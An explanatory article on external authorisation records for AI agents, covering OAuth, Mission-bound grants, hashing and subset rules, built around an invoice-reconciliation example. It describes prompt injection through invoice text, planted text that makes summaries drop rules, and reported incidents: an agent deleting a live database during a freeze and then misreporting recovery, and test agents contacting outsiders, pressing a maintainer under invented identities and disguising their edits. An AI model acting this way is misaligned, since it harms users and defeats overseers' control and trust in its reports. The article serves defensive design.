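# Authorisation records for AI agents: what they contain, how they are enforced and who may create or widen them

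## What is an authorisation record?

An authorisation record is a stored statement of what an AI agent may do, for which task and until when. Software outside the AI model keeps the record and checks the agent's actions against it, and the model cannot edit the record. These records matter because companies now give agents access to mail, files, ledgers and payment systems and let them work for hours or days, mostly without a person watching each step.

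*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) illustrates one proposed design for an authorisation record with the example of a company that asks an agent to reconcile its third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500. Reconciling means comparing each invoice with the company's ledger and correcting the ledger where the two disagree.

The agent is a language model together with the software that runs it, called the harness. A language model alone only produces text. It can affect a ledger because the harness supplies its instructions and carries out its requests. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The harness shows the model descriptions of some tools, such as one that reads an invoice and one that posts a ledger entry. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call,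 that names a tool and fills in the details, such as posting $212.40 against a particular invoice. The harness runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. A quarter's invoices might take hundreds of these rounds. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of a tool as only a proposal, so another part of the system has to decide whether the call goes ahead.

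In each round, the model reads only what the harness places in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window holds instructions, earlier messages and tool results. When the text of a long job outgrows the window, the harness cuts or summarises the older parts. Many harnesses also keep a stored memory, a set of notes in a file or database that the harness can load into the window days later. An instruction such as "nothing over $500" could appear in either place, but an authorisation record has to be stored outside both, because the model can rewrite its own notes and anyone who can send the company an invoice can get text into the window.

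### Identity, ability, grant, credential, approval

People use "permission" to mean several different things, and a system that confuses them will allow the wrong actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives definitions that distinguish most of them.

Authentication establishes who is acting. It lets the accounting system verify that a request came from the invoice agent and not from, say, a payroll script, but it doesn't establish whether the invoice agent is allowed to do what it requested.

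An agent's capability is what it can technically do, which is separate from what it is authorised to do. If the harness offers a tool that deletes suppliers and the accounting system accepts the call, the agent can delete suppliers, whatever anyone intended when they set it up. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish the availability of a tool from authorisation to use it.

In their definition, a grant delegates part of the user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An accounts clerk who may post entries of up to $10,000 can give the agent a limit of $500, but can't let it pay suppliers unless the clerk also has that power. The authorisation record is the stored form of the grant, with its task, limits and end date written down where software can check them.

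To act, the agent also needs a credential, a token or key that the accounting system will accept. Software issues the credential based on the grant, but the system may still accept the credential when the action is no longer authorised. Zhou and Zhang list some of the ways this can happen: another agent may already have spent the whole amount that the task allowed, an earlier attempt at the same action may have succeeded, or somebody may have withdrawn the grant.

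An approval is a single decision by a user or a designated reviewer that either permits one sensitive operation or expands the grant. Suppose the agent finds an error of $700 and the financial controller clicks "yes". She may have meant to approve only this entry, or $700 entries from now on. The click looks the same in both cases, so the system has to establish which she meant before it changes the record.

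### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Much of the thinking behind authorisation records is fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight principles for designing protection into computers. Two of them come up often in work on agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published nearly the same sentence a year earlier in an article about Multics, which Seamons (2017) quotes. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. For example, an agent that can only read invoices and post small adjustments cannot delete the supplier list, even if it badly misreads its task.

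Agents make least privilege harder to apply than it was in 1975. An engineer can study a conventional program and work out what access it needs, but an agent chooses its own plan. The invoice agent might match invoices to ledger entries inside the accounting system, or it might export the whole ledger to an outside analysis service and match them there. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task could be done without them. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan as well. The agent should first look for a plan π that would do the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent currently holds. The system should propose a larger grant, accept a more modest result or ask the user only if the agent finds no such plan.

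Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder call it the primary underpinning of a protection system. They warn about designs that save time by checking once and remembering the result, because if someone's authority then changes, the remembered result is wrong until the system updates it. An agent that runs for days leaves plenty of time for such changes. One tool call may also start work by other agents and outside services, which a check on the first call does not cover.

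The confused deputy is a failure that can get past both rules if only the requester's identity is checked. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers there gave a compiler, a program that translates other people's programs, the right to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the billing data was lost.

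Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. Hardy says it became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler the extra right. The compiler then held authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not mark which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was to pass capabilities instead of file names. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability, in this older sense, as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

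An invoice agent is much like that compiler, except that a far wider range of input can steer it. A supplier could add a line to an invoice telling the reader to update the bank details on file. The supplier has no access to the company's records, but the agent may have, and if the model follows the instruction, the accounting system receives a valid request from a known agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a way round authorisation, a confused deputy problem in which untrusted content exploits the user's authority. That seems right for most of the cases that matter here, and it means the defence need not rely on the model alone. Even if nobody can train a model to ignore every planted instruction, a check outside the model can still refuse a change of bank details that the grant never covered.

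### What OAuth provides

Many services already use OAuth 2.0 to give software limited access to a person's account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print the photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she would have to give the printing service her password, and with it access to everything in her account. Instead, she logs in to a server trusted by the photo site and agrees to the access. The server then issues the printing service its own limited credential.

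In OAuth's terms, the printing service is the client. The authorisation server takes the woman's consent and issues the credential. The photo site is the resource server, which holds the data and checks the credential when a request arrives. The credential is an access token, a string that represents certain kinds of access, called scopes, for a certain time. Scopes are usually short labels such as "read photos". Access tokens tend to expire quickly, so the client may also hold a refresh token. It sends this to the authorisation server, never to the photo site, to get a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one, and the woman doesn't need to be present.

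In Hardt's text, an "authorization grant" is a credential that the client exchanges for an access token, not a grant in Zhou and Zhang's sense.

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, whose affiliations include AWS, OpenAI and Okta, propose applying OAuth and related standards to agents without defining new protocols. In OAuth terms, the invoice agent is a client, the accounting system is the resource server, and the company's login service can act as the authorisation server.

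### Why a token is not a record of the task

Suppose that on 12 October the finance director hands the reconciliation over to outside auditors and tells her staff that the agent's job is cancelled. If nobody tells the authorisation server, the agent's access token still works, and when it expires the agent can use its refresh token to get another. So the agent keeps posting adjustments. Each token is valid and each request is within scope, and no component checks whether the task has been cancelled. McGuinness wrote his proposal to close this gap. The director could have the tokens revoked, but somebody would need to know which ones. An agent on a long job collects tokens from several services separately, and ordinary OAuth has no object that ties them to one task.

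McGuinness examines whether any existing OAuth object could serve as an authorisation record. A scope expresses authority but not the task it is for. An access token has an identifier, but it identifies only the token. A refresh token extends access without committing anyone to a bounded, approved set of powers. The log entry for the user's consent comes closest because it proves that an approval took place, but it does not constrain the work that follows.

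The credential can also lose detail from the user's instruction. Zhou and Zhang give the case of a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a general credential to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential as genuine and will deliver anything to anyone. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which McGuinness builds on, helps prevent this by letting a token carry structured limits, such as a ceiling of $500 per entry. However, the token can still remain valid after the task ends.

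His answer is a separate object, a "Mission", which the authorisation server stores when a person approves the task. The server issues and refreshes tokens only until somebody revokes the Mission or its end date passes. Tokens already in circulation can keep working until they expire, and entries already posted remain. McGuinness says a Mission adds overhead and no benefit for a single request. It is also only a proposal, whereas OAuth has been a published standard since 2012. His July 2026 text is an individual submission in the form of an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standard. Such drafts lapse after six months at most.

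### What a record can enforce, and who may change it

Writers on these records disagree about two things. One is how much a record can enforce. Software can easily compare an amount with a limit or a date with a deadline. Whether an action serves the purpose of the task is much harder to check, and McGuinness leaves that question outside his design. In his example, one success criterion is that each adjustment refers to a source invoice. But he forbids the authorisation server to use success criteria to limit authority, so a $480 adjustment that refers to no invoice would pass. Two entries of $450 that together correct a $900 error would also pass, because the basic design has no running totals. He leaves totals to an experimental companion draft and the checking of individual actions to a separate layer. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Mission*, wants every later authorisation evaluated against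 the approved mission. A person or a program must then judge whether a given ledger entry fits a purpose written in ordinary words, and may judge wrongly.

The other disagreement concerns who may change the record. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that finding out whether a man named O'Hara can read file X takes more than checking the list of people with access. One must also check whether O'Hara can change the list, whether he can change the rules about who changes the list, and so on. Similarly, a $500 limit does not restrain the invoice agent if the agent can edit the limit, and does little to restrain it if a busy colleague will edit the limit at the agent's request.

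In McGuinness's design, an agent's authority never widens after approval, so a larger grant needs a new approval. Zhou and Zhang are less strict. They would let a user agree in advance that the agent may act on instructions from a manager's task list, within a fixed set of actions. In both designs a person sets the outer limit. That person could be the clerk who wants the quarter closed by Friday, someone at the company that runs the agent, or someone with no stake in the job. McGuinness's draft requires one accountable approver, who may be the user or an administrator, and leaves approval by more than one party for later.

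## Why not let the model remember what it may do?

The easiest way to limit an agent is to tell it the limit. Finance staff could write "no adjustment over $500" into the invoice agent's instructions and trust the model to obey, with no record to store and no check to build. This can work well on short jobs. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a company rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them for something the rule forbade. The models went ahead in 47% of trials without the rule, but in none of the 189 trials with the rule in view.

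Relying on a model to remember what it may do is harder on long jobs, for four reasons. A limit can disappear from the model's context or go out of date. The model can mistake text from another source for permission. It can break a limit that is still in its context. And after something has gone wrong, its account of what it was allowed to do may be false. The evidence is much better for some of these problems than for others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

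### Limits drop out of summaries

In a long job, a harness may replace the earlier text with a summary, usually written by a model. Developers call this compaction. The summary is meant to let the agent continue the job, which it can do without knowing what it must not do, so the summary may omit those prohibitions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this on an agent that could list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once a session passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments, not access tokens), the harness compacted it into a summary. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary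 had left out the instruction to wait. One fairly small open model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as the agent and wrote the summaries, so the 30% rate may not apply to other agents.

Stronger models lose limits too, though some lose far fewer. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran several of them on jobs that last hours. In one job the agent had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read. Three rules barred it from copying the original, using the internet, and passing off a wrapper around the original as new work. On average the first summary had lost about one of the three rules, and the tenth had lost about two. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a lost rule doesn't come back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, even though the summary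 prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. They reason that an agent can work out what it was building by rereading its own files, whereas a ban exists only in the conversation. Users can't detect the loss from the quality of the work either. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge, task scores hardly changed when the researchers forced compaction to happen earlier.

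*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten kinds of office and technical work in which a forbidden action was available but a permitted route would also finish the job. In one, the agent could prepare to roll back a faulty software release but needed the release owner's approval to carry it out. When the summary left out the limits, agents took the forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs, but none did when the same tasks were replayed with the limits intact. In four of the ten settings, the study also tried a summary that kept the limits, and again no agent overstepped, compared with 87% when the limits were missing. The study removed the limits on purpose, so these percentages measure how often agents overstep once limits are missing, not how often limits get lost.

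The obvious repair is to keep the rules where the summariser can't alter them, and it works. Chen found that compaction left a rule intact when it was in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses put at the start of the window and never summarise. When the same rule was in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool result, violations rose by 33 to 50 percentage points after compaction. When the harness put the rule back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, violations in Chen's main test fell to zero. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract users' limits and attach them to each summary. Over 90% of the limits survived, compared with 17% on average without the program.

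This is the best argument for leaving permissions in the prompt, but even in these designs, the limits survive because software keeps a copy that the summarising model cannot rewrite. People still disagree about whether the model should apply those limits.

A protected copy can also be out of date. If the finance director cancels the reconciliation on 12 October, the protected text in the agent's window still describes a live job until somebody changes it. The model cannot act on a decision that never reaches its window. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has already queued a message when the recipient's details change or someone withdraws approval. A saved approval that outlives its task causes a similar problem. An external record can also go stale if nobody updates it, but there is only one copy to update, and software can read it again before every action.

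### Retrieved text can pose as permission

Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source entitled to grant authority. Suppose a user allows an agent to send a report to the contact at a partner firm. The agent looks in a trusted directory and finds that the contact is Alice. It can send her the report, because the directory only identifies the recipient the user already allowed. The agent then retrieves a document containing an instruction to copy in Bob. Even if the document is relevant and otherwise accurate, sending the report to Bob would add a recipient the user never allowed. Only someone with the authority to widen the grant can approve that, and a retrieved document has no such authority.

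Limiting what a source can say doesn't solve this. In another of their examples, a source may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release outside the company. Even an answer containing so little information can cause confidential data to leave the company. The system has to check who is answering and whether that person is allowed to decide.

The user's instruction, the directory entry and the document are all text in a context window. A harness can label them by origin, but compaction tends to blur the labels. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. It points out that the summarising model may then write a plan of its own, which the agent cannot tell apart from an established fact. Something similar happened, without an attacker, in one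 of Wang and colleagues' inbox sessions. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

An attacker can make matters worse by planting text that the agent reads while working and that tries to get the summariser to leave a rule out. Chen tested this attack. The first version did no better overall than ordinary compaction, with violations in 28% of trials against 30%, but it did work on GLM-5.1, raising violations from zero after ordinary compaction to 22% of trials. After Chen refined the text, it worked on every model, including one that had resisted the first version completely and now broke the rule in 65% of trials. The attack deletes a prohibition rather than forging a permission, but the effect is the same for an agent that relies on its context window to determine what it may do.

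Planted text cannot delete a limit from an external record, provided that nothing the agent reads can write to the record.

### Models overstep limits they can still see

Keeping a limit in view makes a model more likely to respect it, but the evidence on how much more likely is mixed.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports the most worrying figures, from 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each model worked through a scripted software fault under eight formatting rules, three requiring something and five forbidding something. In some trials, Gamage added descriptions of 20 extra cloud tools to fill more of the context window. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn but only 33% at the sixteenth, though it included a required incident number in every response. The trials never exceeded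 about 35,000 tokens, far less than these models can hold, so the ban was still in the window. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules. Most of the models are now old, and a stray bullet point does no harm, so these percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to ignore a spending limit.

Tests with more serious actions give lower figures. In an earlier part of their study, covering six other kinds of work, Ying and colleagues left the limits fully visible and made a forbidden action available. Agents took it in 9.33% of 300 runs. The same five models took no forbidden action in the 250 later runs with visible limits, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the task. Wang and colleagues tried repeating the instruction to wait immediately after compaction, which cut the sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. The remaining deletions may have happened because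 the summary still described the job as a deletion task. In the program-rebuilding job, Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules against it were still in the window, so forgetting can't explain why it began.

A good current model may well respect a plain limit nearly every time, but an agent on a long job has many chances to fail. Suppose the invoice agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping on each of 500 ledger entries. The probability that it oversteps at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Software that compares each amount with $500 applies the limit the same way to every entry.

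### The agent's account is poor evidence

After an incident, someone will want to know what the agent was allowed to do and whether it kept to that. The agent may be unable to answer correctly, even if it tries to be honest. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, 75 of the 100 summaries no longer contained the instruction to wait, so an agent working from one of them would have had no record of it to consult.

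A model can also show signs of good behaviour while breaking a rule. One of Gamage's rules required the model to end every response with the marker "AUDIT-OK". Gamage found responses that carried the marker and met the other two positive requirements but broke a ban. A monitor that checked only for the marker would have passed them. The models were following a formatting rule, not assessing themselves, so the finding is more a warning about careless monitoring than evidence of dishonesty.

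UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* give a second-hand account of a false report by a coding agent in July 2025. SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was nine days into an eleven-day project using the agent on the development platform Replit. The user had repeatedly declared a freeze on changes, but the agent made a destructive change to the live database, and the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies disappeared. The agent then reported that nobody could undo the damage, but a restore worked.

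According to the slides, the freeze existed only as words, one credential opened both the development database and the live one, no person saw the exact change before it ran, and the agent's own account was the only record. An external authorisation record would probably have prevented the loss. If the user had been able to enter the freeze in it, a check in front of the live database would have refused the change, whether the agent had forgotten the freeze, misread it or ignored it. The shared credential would still have been a weakness, because an agent that holds a working key to the live database can bypass any check that sits only in its usual tools.

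### When nobody has stated the limit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different problem in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

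AISI had not told these agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction, so the agents had not forgotten anything. AISI had also deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it had misconfigured some of the prompts. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, not a containment failure, because the agents did more than anyone had meant to authorise and did it without breaking out of the test environment.

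Whether an external record would have stopped them depends on what AISI had put in it. A record that repeated the actual settings would have allowed every connection. But AISI opened the internet so that agents could download tools. A record that allowed only downloads from approved sites, with no posting or messaging, would have blocked the approach to the maintainer, so long as the network enforced it. Nobody would have needed to foresee invented identities, because a record can list what the agent may do and exclude everything else. A prompt usually lists what an agent must not do, which leaves open anything its writer failed to imagine. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions outside the test's scope as they happen.

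In the AISI runs, an agent left public messages telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents retrieved the messages and used them. A grant restricted to named accounts would have made those instructions useless.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests, trained the model further for long tasks, gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. An authorisation record would have stopped any single action outside a grant, but not a series of permitted steps that added up to something nobody wanted. Monitoring the whole sequence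 might catch that sort of failure.

### What a record cannot judge

The best reason to keep relying on the model's judgement is that a fixed rule cannot be used to check whether a permitted action serves the objective. The UT Austin slides give the example of software that publishes students' marks, where the operating system "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one". Similarly, the invoice agent's record does not distinguish the unsupported $480 adjustment from a valid one. A model that has read the invoices may detect that nothing supports the entry, or that a supplier has billed twice.

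Models also observe some limits that nobody wrote down. Four of Chen's nine tasks involved actions that models often refuse without being told to, such as disclosing a customer's social security number or turning off audit logging. Compaction caused no additional violations in those two examples. Across all four tasks, it raised the violation rate by 6 percentage points, compared with 50 for rules particular to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit. General training can teach a model to protect a customer's private data, but not how much a particular clerk may spend this week.

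So the two layers fail in different places, as some situations from the invoice job show.

| Situation | Check against the record | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posts a $700 adjustment after a summary has lost the $500 limit | Refuses it | Has no limit to apply |
| A line in an invoice asks for a change of bank details | Refuses it, because the grant covers only ledger adjustments | May notice the trick or may follow it |
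| The finance director cancels the job while the agent is working | Refuses further entries once the record shows the cancellation | Cannot know unless someone tells it |
| The agent prepares a $480 adjustment that matches no invoice | Allows it | May notice the mismatch |
| A permitted email to a supplier contains another customer's private data | Allows it, if the check covers only the recipient | Will often refuse |

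The first three rows matter more to a company deciding where to store a permission, because they concern facts about a particular grant that the model can lose or never receive. The last two are reasons to use a capable model and watch what it does, but they don't justify letting it hold the only copy of its limits.

A harness can also use both layers by copying the current record into the window after each compaction, much as Chen did with the company rules. The model can then plan within its limits and avoid requests that would fail, while the enforcement point reads the record itself. If the copy in the window is wrong, the agent usually either makes a call that is refused or doesn't take a step that is permitted. A mistake in the record is more serious because the check will enforce it.

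## What must a record contain to bind an agent to one objective?

The limits in an authorisation record have to be exact enough for a program to compare and plain enough for a person to approve. McGuinness specified such a record in version 00 of an individual draft, which he submitted on 6 July 2026. He does not appear to have submitted another version by early October, and the draft expires on 7 January 2027 unless he renews it.

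### The fields of the invoice record

McGuinness's record for the invoice job has 14 fields.

| Field | Value in the invoice record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A long random string | Names the grant in tokens and logs |
| `issuer` | The company's authorisation server | Identifies the server that holds the record |
| `state` | Active | The server issues tokens only in this state |
| `intent` | The goal, the accounting system's address and an end date | Keeps the task as the approver accepted it |
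| `authority_set` | Read third-quarter invoices; post entries of up to $500 | Sets the scope |
| `subject` | An employee | Names the user |
| `approver` | The same employee | Names the person accountable for the approval |
| `client_id` | The invoice agent | Names the agent that submitted the task |
| `policy_version` | Version 17 of the company's rules | Shows which rules the server used to work out the scope |
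| `approval_event_id` | A unique string | Stops a repeated message from counting as a second approval |
| `created_at` | The time of approval | Dates the grant |
| `expires_at` | 31 December 2026 | Ends the grant; no token from this server may outlast it |
| `authority_hash` | A fingerprint of the scope | Reveals changes to the scope |
| `intent_hash` | A fingerprint of the task | Reveals changes to the task |

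Only the state can change after approval. The server fixes everything else when it creates the record.

The authority set has two entries. The first lets the agent read invoices in the accounting system that were issued between 1 July and 30 September 2026. The agent may share this power with helper agents, and they may share it with their own helpers, who cannot share it further. The second lets the agent write journal entries, which are postings to the ledger, of up to $500 each. The agent cannot share this power, because McGuinness makes every power unshareable unless the record explicitly allows sharing.

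The write entry has no date limit, so it would let the agent post a $300 correction to a March invoice, even though the agent could not open that invoice to check the figure. An approver who wanted to allow corrections only to third-quarter invoices would have to notice that the date limit was missing and ask for one.

The record names the user and the approver separately because an administrator may approve a job on an employee's behalf. The authorisation server must then establish for itself which employee the grant is for, because an agent allowed to name its own user might choose one with more authority.

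In OAuth, the agent's identifier names an application, so two copies of the invoice agent running at once would share it. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a proposed alternative to OAuth for agents, gives each running copy its own identifier and signing key, so a company can cut off one compromised copy and leave the others working. McGuinness leaves the identity of individual copies to companion drafts.

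The record has no field for the agent's plan. The agent may match invoices in any order and change its method halfway through, but changing its plan does not expand its authority.

McGuinness recommends a separate record for each task, even when one agent does several. If a company instead approved one record for "finance work" and kept it open all year, the record would come to include powers for unrelated jobs, and anyone who took over the agent would get all of them.

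Putting the record's identifier in a token binds the agent only if the server also derives the token's authority from the approved record, refuses anything broader and stops issuing tokens when the record is no longer active. By McGuinness's definition, a system that carries the identifier without these steps does not implement his draft.

### Why the goal grants nothing

The `intent` field includes a goal in ordinary English, such as reconciling the third-quarter invoices and posting adjustments under $500, but McGuinness gives this goal no authority. The authorisation server works out the authority set from the intent and its own rules, the approver consents to that set, and the accounting system enforces only that set.

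One reason is that the agent's side submits the intent. If the goal itself granted authority, the agent, or anyone who had planted text in its context, could give the agent new permissions. The server therefore treats the whole intent as a proposal from an untrusted source. On the approval screen, it must show the agent's wording as plain text, visibly separate from the authority set, so that the approver doesn't mistake a cleverly worded goal for the scope. It also rejects any top-level field that the draft does not define, because an agent could otherwise add its own `authority_hash`.

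The other reason is that a sentence is too imprecise to enforce. In this example, the goal refers to adjustments *under* $500, but the authority set allows adjustments up to and including $500.00, so an adjustment of exactly $500 violates the goal but passes the check. The difference is trivial here, but it would matter if a server turned "tidy up the supplier list" into permission to delete suppliers.

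Nothing in the design guarantees that the authority set matches the goal. Two servers may derive different sets from the same goal, which McGuinness accepts because each organisation has its own policy. But he requires the approver to see the derived authority, so an approval screen that shows only the goal does not conform to the draft. The `policy_version` field lets an auditor find the rules the server applied.

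Some other parts of the intent are binding. In the example, the approver must log in with more than one proof of identity, and the server may issue tokens at most 200 times. Each token lasts five minutes, so an agent working without pause would use up all 200 in just under 17 hours, long before the end date in December.

### What the two hashes prove

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. McGuinness uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing $500 to $600 in the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

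The server computes both hashes in the same way:

1. It puts the data in an envelope with three parts: `typ`, a label for the kind of data; `iss`, the server's own address; and `value`, the data itself.
2. It writes the envelope in canonical JSON. JSON is a common text format for structured data, and the canonical form fixes details such as spacing and the order of field names, so that different programs produce identical bytes.
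3. It applies SHA-256 to those bytes.
4. It writes the result as 43 letters, digits and symbols after the prefix `sha-256:`.

With C for the conversion to canonical JSON, S for the authority set and I for the intent, the two values are:

```
authority_hash = SHA-256(C({typ: "mission-authority-set", iss: server, value: S}))
intent_hash    = SHA-256(C({typ: "mission-intent", iss: server, value: I}))
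```

The label prevents anyone from passing off a task's hash as a scope's hash. The address ties the hash to one server, so nobody can move an approved scope to another server and claim it is approved there.

Records with the same meaning can still produce different hashes in canonical JSON. It keeps lists in their original order, so swapping the read and write entries would change the hash. It also leaves text values unchanged, so "500" and "500.00" produce different hashes even though the server treats them as the same amount when it compares limits. The hashes printed in the invoice record are placeholders, but McGuinness gives two calculated examples in an appendix for testing.

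Every token issued under the grant carries the `authority_hash`. Anyone who holds the full authority set can recompute the hash and confirm that the set is the one the server recorded at approval. A service that receives a token covering only August invoices can't verify the hash from the token, because the hash covers the whole set, but it can keep the hash for an auditor.

The `authority_hash` doesn't identify the task either. If the employee approves the same two entries again for an unrelated job, both records will have the same `authority_hash`. Their random identifiers will differ, so a log has to include those to distinguish the jobs.

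The `intent_hash` makes changes to the task description detectable. If somebody edited the goal from "under $500" to "under $5,000" after an incident, to make a large adjustment look authorised, the new text would not match the original hash. But a matching `intent_hash` does not prove that the scope was a fair reading of the goal. Neither hash proves what the approver saw on the screen or understood. A companion draft adds a third hash for a structured copy of what the server disclosed to her.

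These hashes contain no secret, so someone who can edit the server's database could change the goal and calculate a matching `intent_hash`. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the record with a copy of the hash that the culprit could not reach. In the basic design, the signed tokens that leave the server carry the `authority_hash` but not the `intent_hash`. Both hashes also leave out the names of the user, the approver and the agent, so a company that needs to prove who approved a grant will also need protected logs.

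### The subset rule

The agent rarely needs its whole scope at once. While checking August's invoices, it could use a token that reads only those, so anyone who stole the token would get very little. Before issuing such a token, the server has to check that the token is narrower than the grant.

McGuinness does this by comparing a requested entry, A, with an approved entry, B. A is a subset of B if all of these conditions hold:

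1. The resources that A covers are all within those that B covers.
2. Every action in A is within some action in B.
3. Every constraint in B also appears in A, and A's value for it is no broader than B's.

In symbols, write R for an entry's resources, P for its permitted actions and K for the names of its constraints. Then A is a subset of B when

- R(A) ⊆ R(B);
- for every a in P(A), there is some b in P(B) such that a ≤ b; and
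- for every k in K(B), k is also in K(A) and A(k) ≤ B(k).

Here ≤ means "no broader than", and each kind of constraint has its own definition of ≤. A may add constraints that B lacks. The server must refuse any requested entry unless it is a subset of at least one approved entry.

Applied to the invoice grant, the rule gives these results.

| Requested entry | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices issued from 1 to 31 August | Passes | Both dates lie inside the approved period |
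| Read third-quarter invoices of one named subsidiary | Passes | It keeps both dates and adds a limit |
| Post entries of up to $600 | Fails | 600 is more than 500 |
| Read invoices, with no dates given | Fails | The approved date limits are missing |
| Read invoices issued since 1 July, with no closing date | Fails | One of the two date limits is missing |
| Post entries of up to €400 | Fails | The rule does not convert currencies |
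| Read August invoices and post entries of up to $300, in a single entry | Fails | No single approved entry allows both actions |

The agent could get the authority in the last row by requesting two separate entries. The rows with missing dates are more important. Many programs ignore a missing limit or treat it as a default, but McGuinness treats it as the broadest possible value. If a program omits the dates from its request by mistake, the request is therefore refused, and the program doesn't get access to every invoice the company has ever received.

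Resources and actions normally have to match exactly, but a record can also approve everything beneath an address, or a family of actions. Approval for `invoices.*` covers every action whose name begins with `invoices.`, such as `invoices.read` and `invoices.q3.export`. The invoice grant approves only `invoices.read`, so a request for `invoices.*` fails. McGuinness wants servers to treat a family as high-risk and show the approver how broad it is, because a service might later add an action such as `invoices.delete`.

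The same rule applies when the agent passes authority to a helper. The helper's token can grant no more than the agent's, which must fit within the record, so a chain of helpers cannot enlarge the grant. The test checks only whether a token fits the grant, so the accounting system must still compare each ledger entry with the $500 limit.

### Limits on invoices nobody has seen

When the employee approves the job, she may not know which invoices the agent will need. Some may not have arrived yet. She could approve a list of invoice numbers and have to amend it repeatedly, or she could approve access to every invoice. McGuinness instead suggests setting limits that every eligible invoice must satisfy, including any that arrive after she approves the job.

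The grant covers an invoice dated 28 September that arrives two weeks after the approval, though nobody at the company had seen it when she approved. It doesn't cover an invoice dated 2 October for work done in September, even if an accountant would count the cost in the third quarter. The limit applies to the date of issue because a program can check that reliably.

The draft defines five constraints that different systems should interpret alike:

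- `max_amount` is the most money that a single action may involve, in a stated currency.
- `resource_issued_after` and `resource_issued_before` set the earliest and latest times of issue.
- `tenant` restricts the agent to one organisation's data in software that several organisations share.
- `recipient_domain` restricts messages or other transfers to recipients at one internet domain, including its subdomains.

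For each constraint, McGuinness also defines how to combine two values. Limits of $500 and $300 combine to give $300. Combining a dollar limit with a euro limit fails, as does combining two different tenants.

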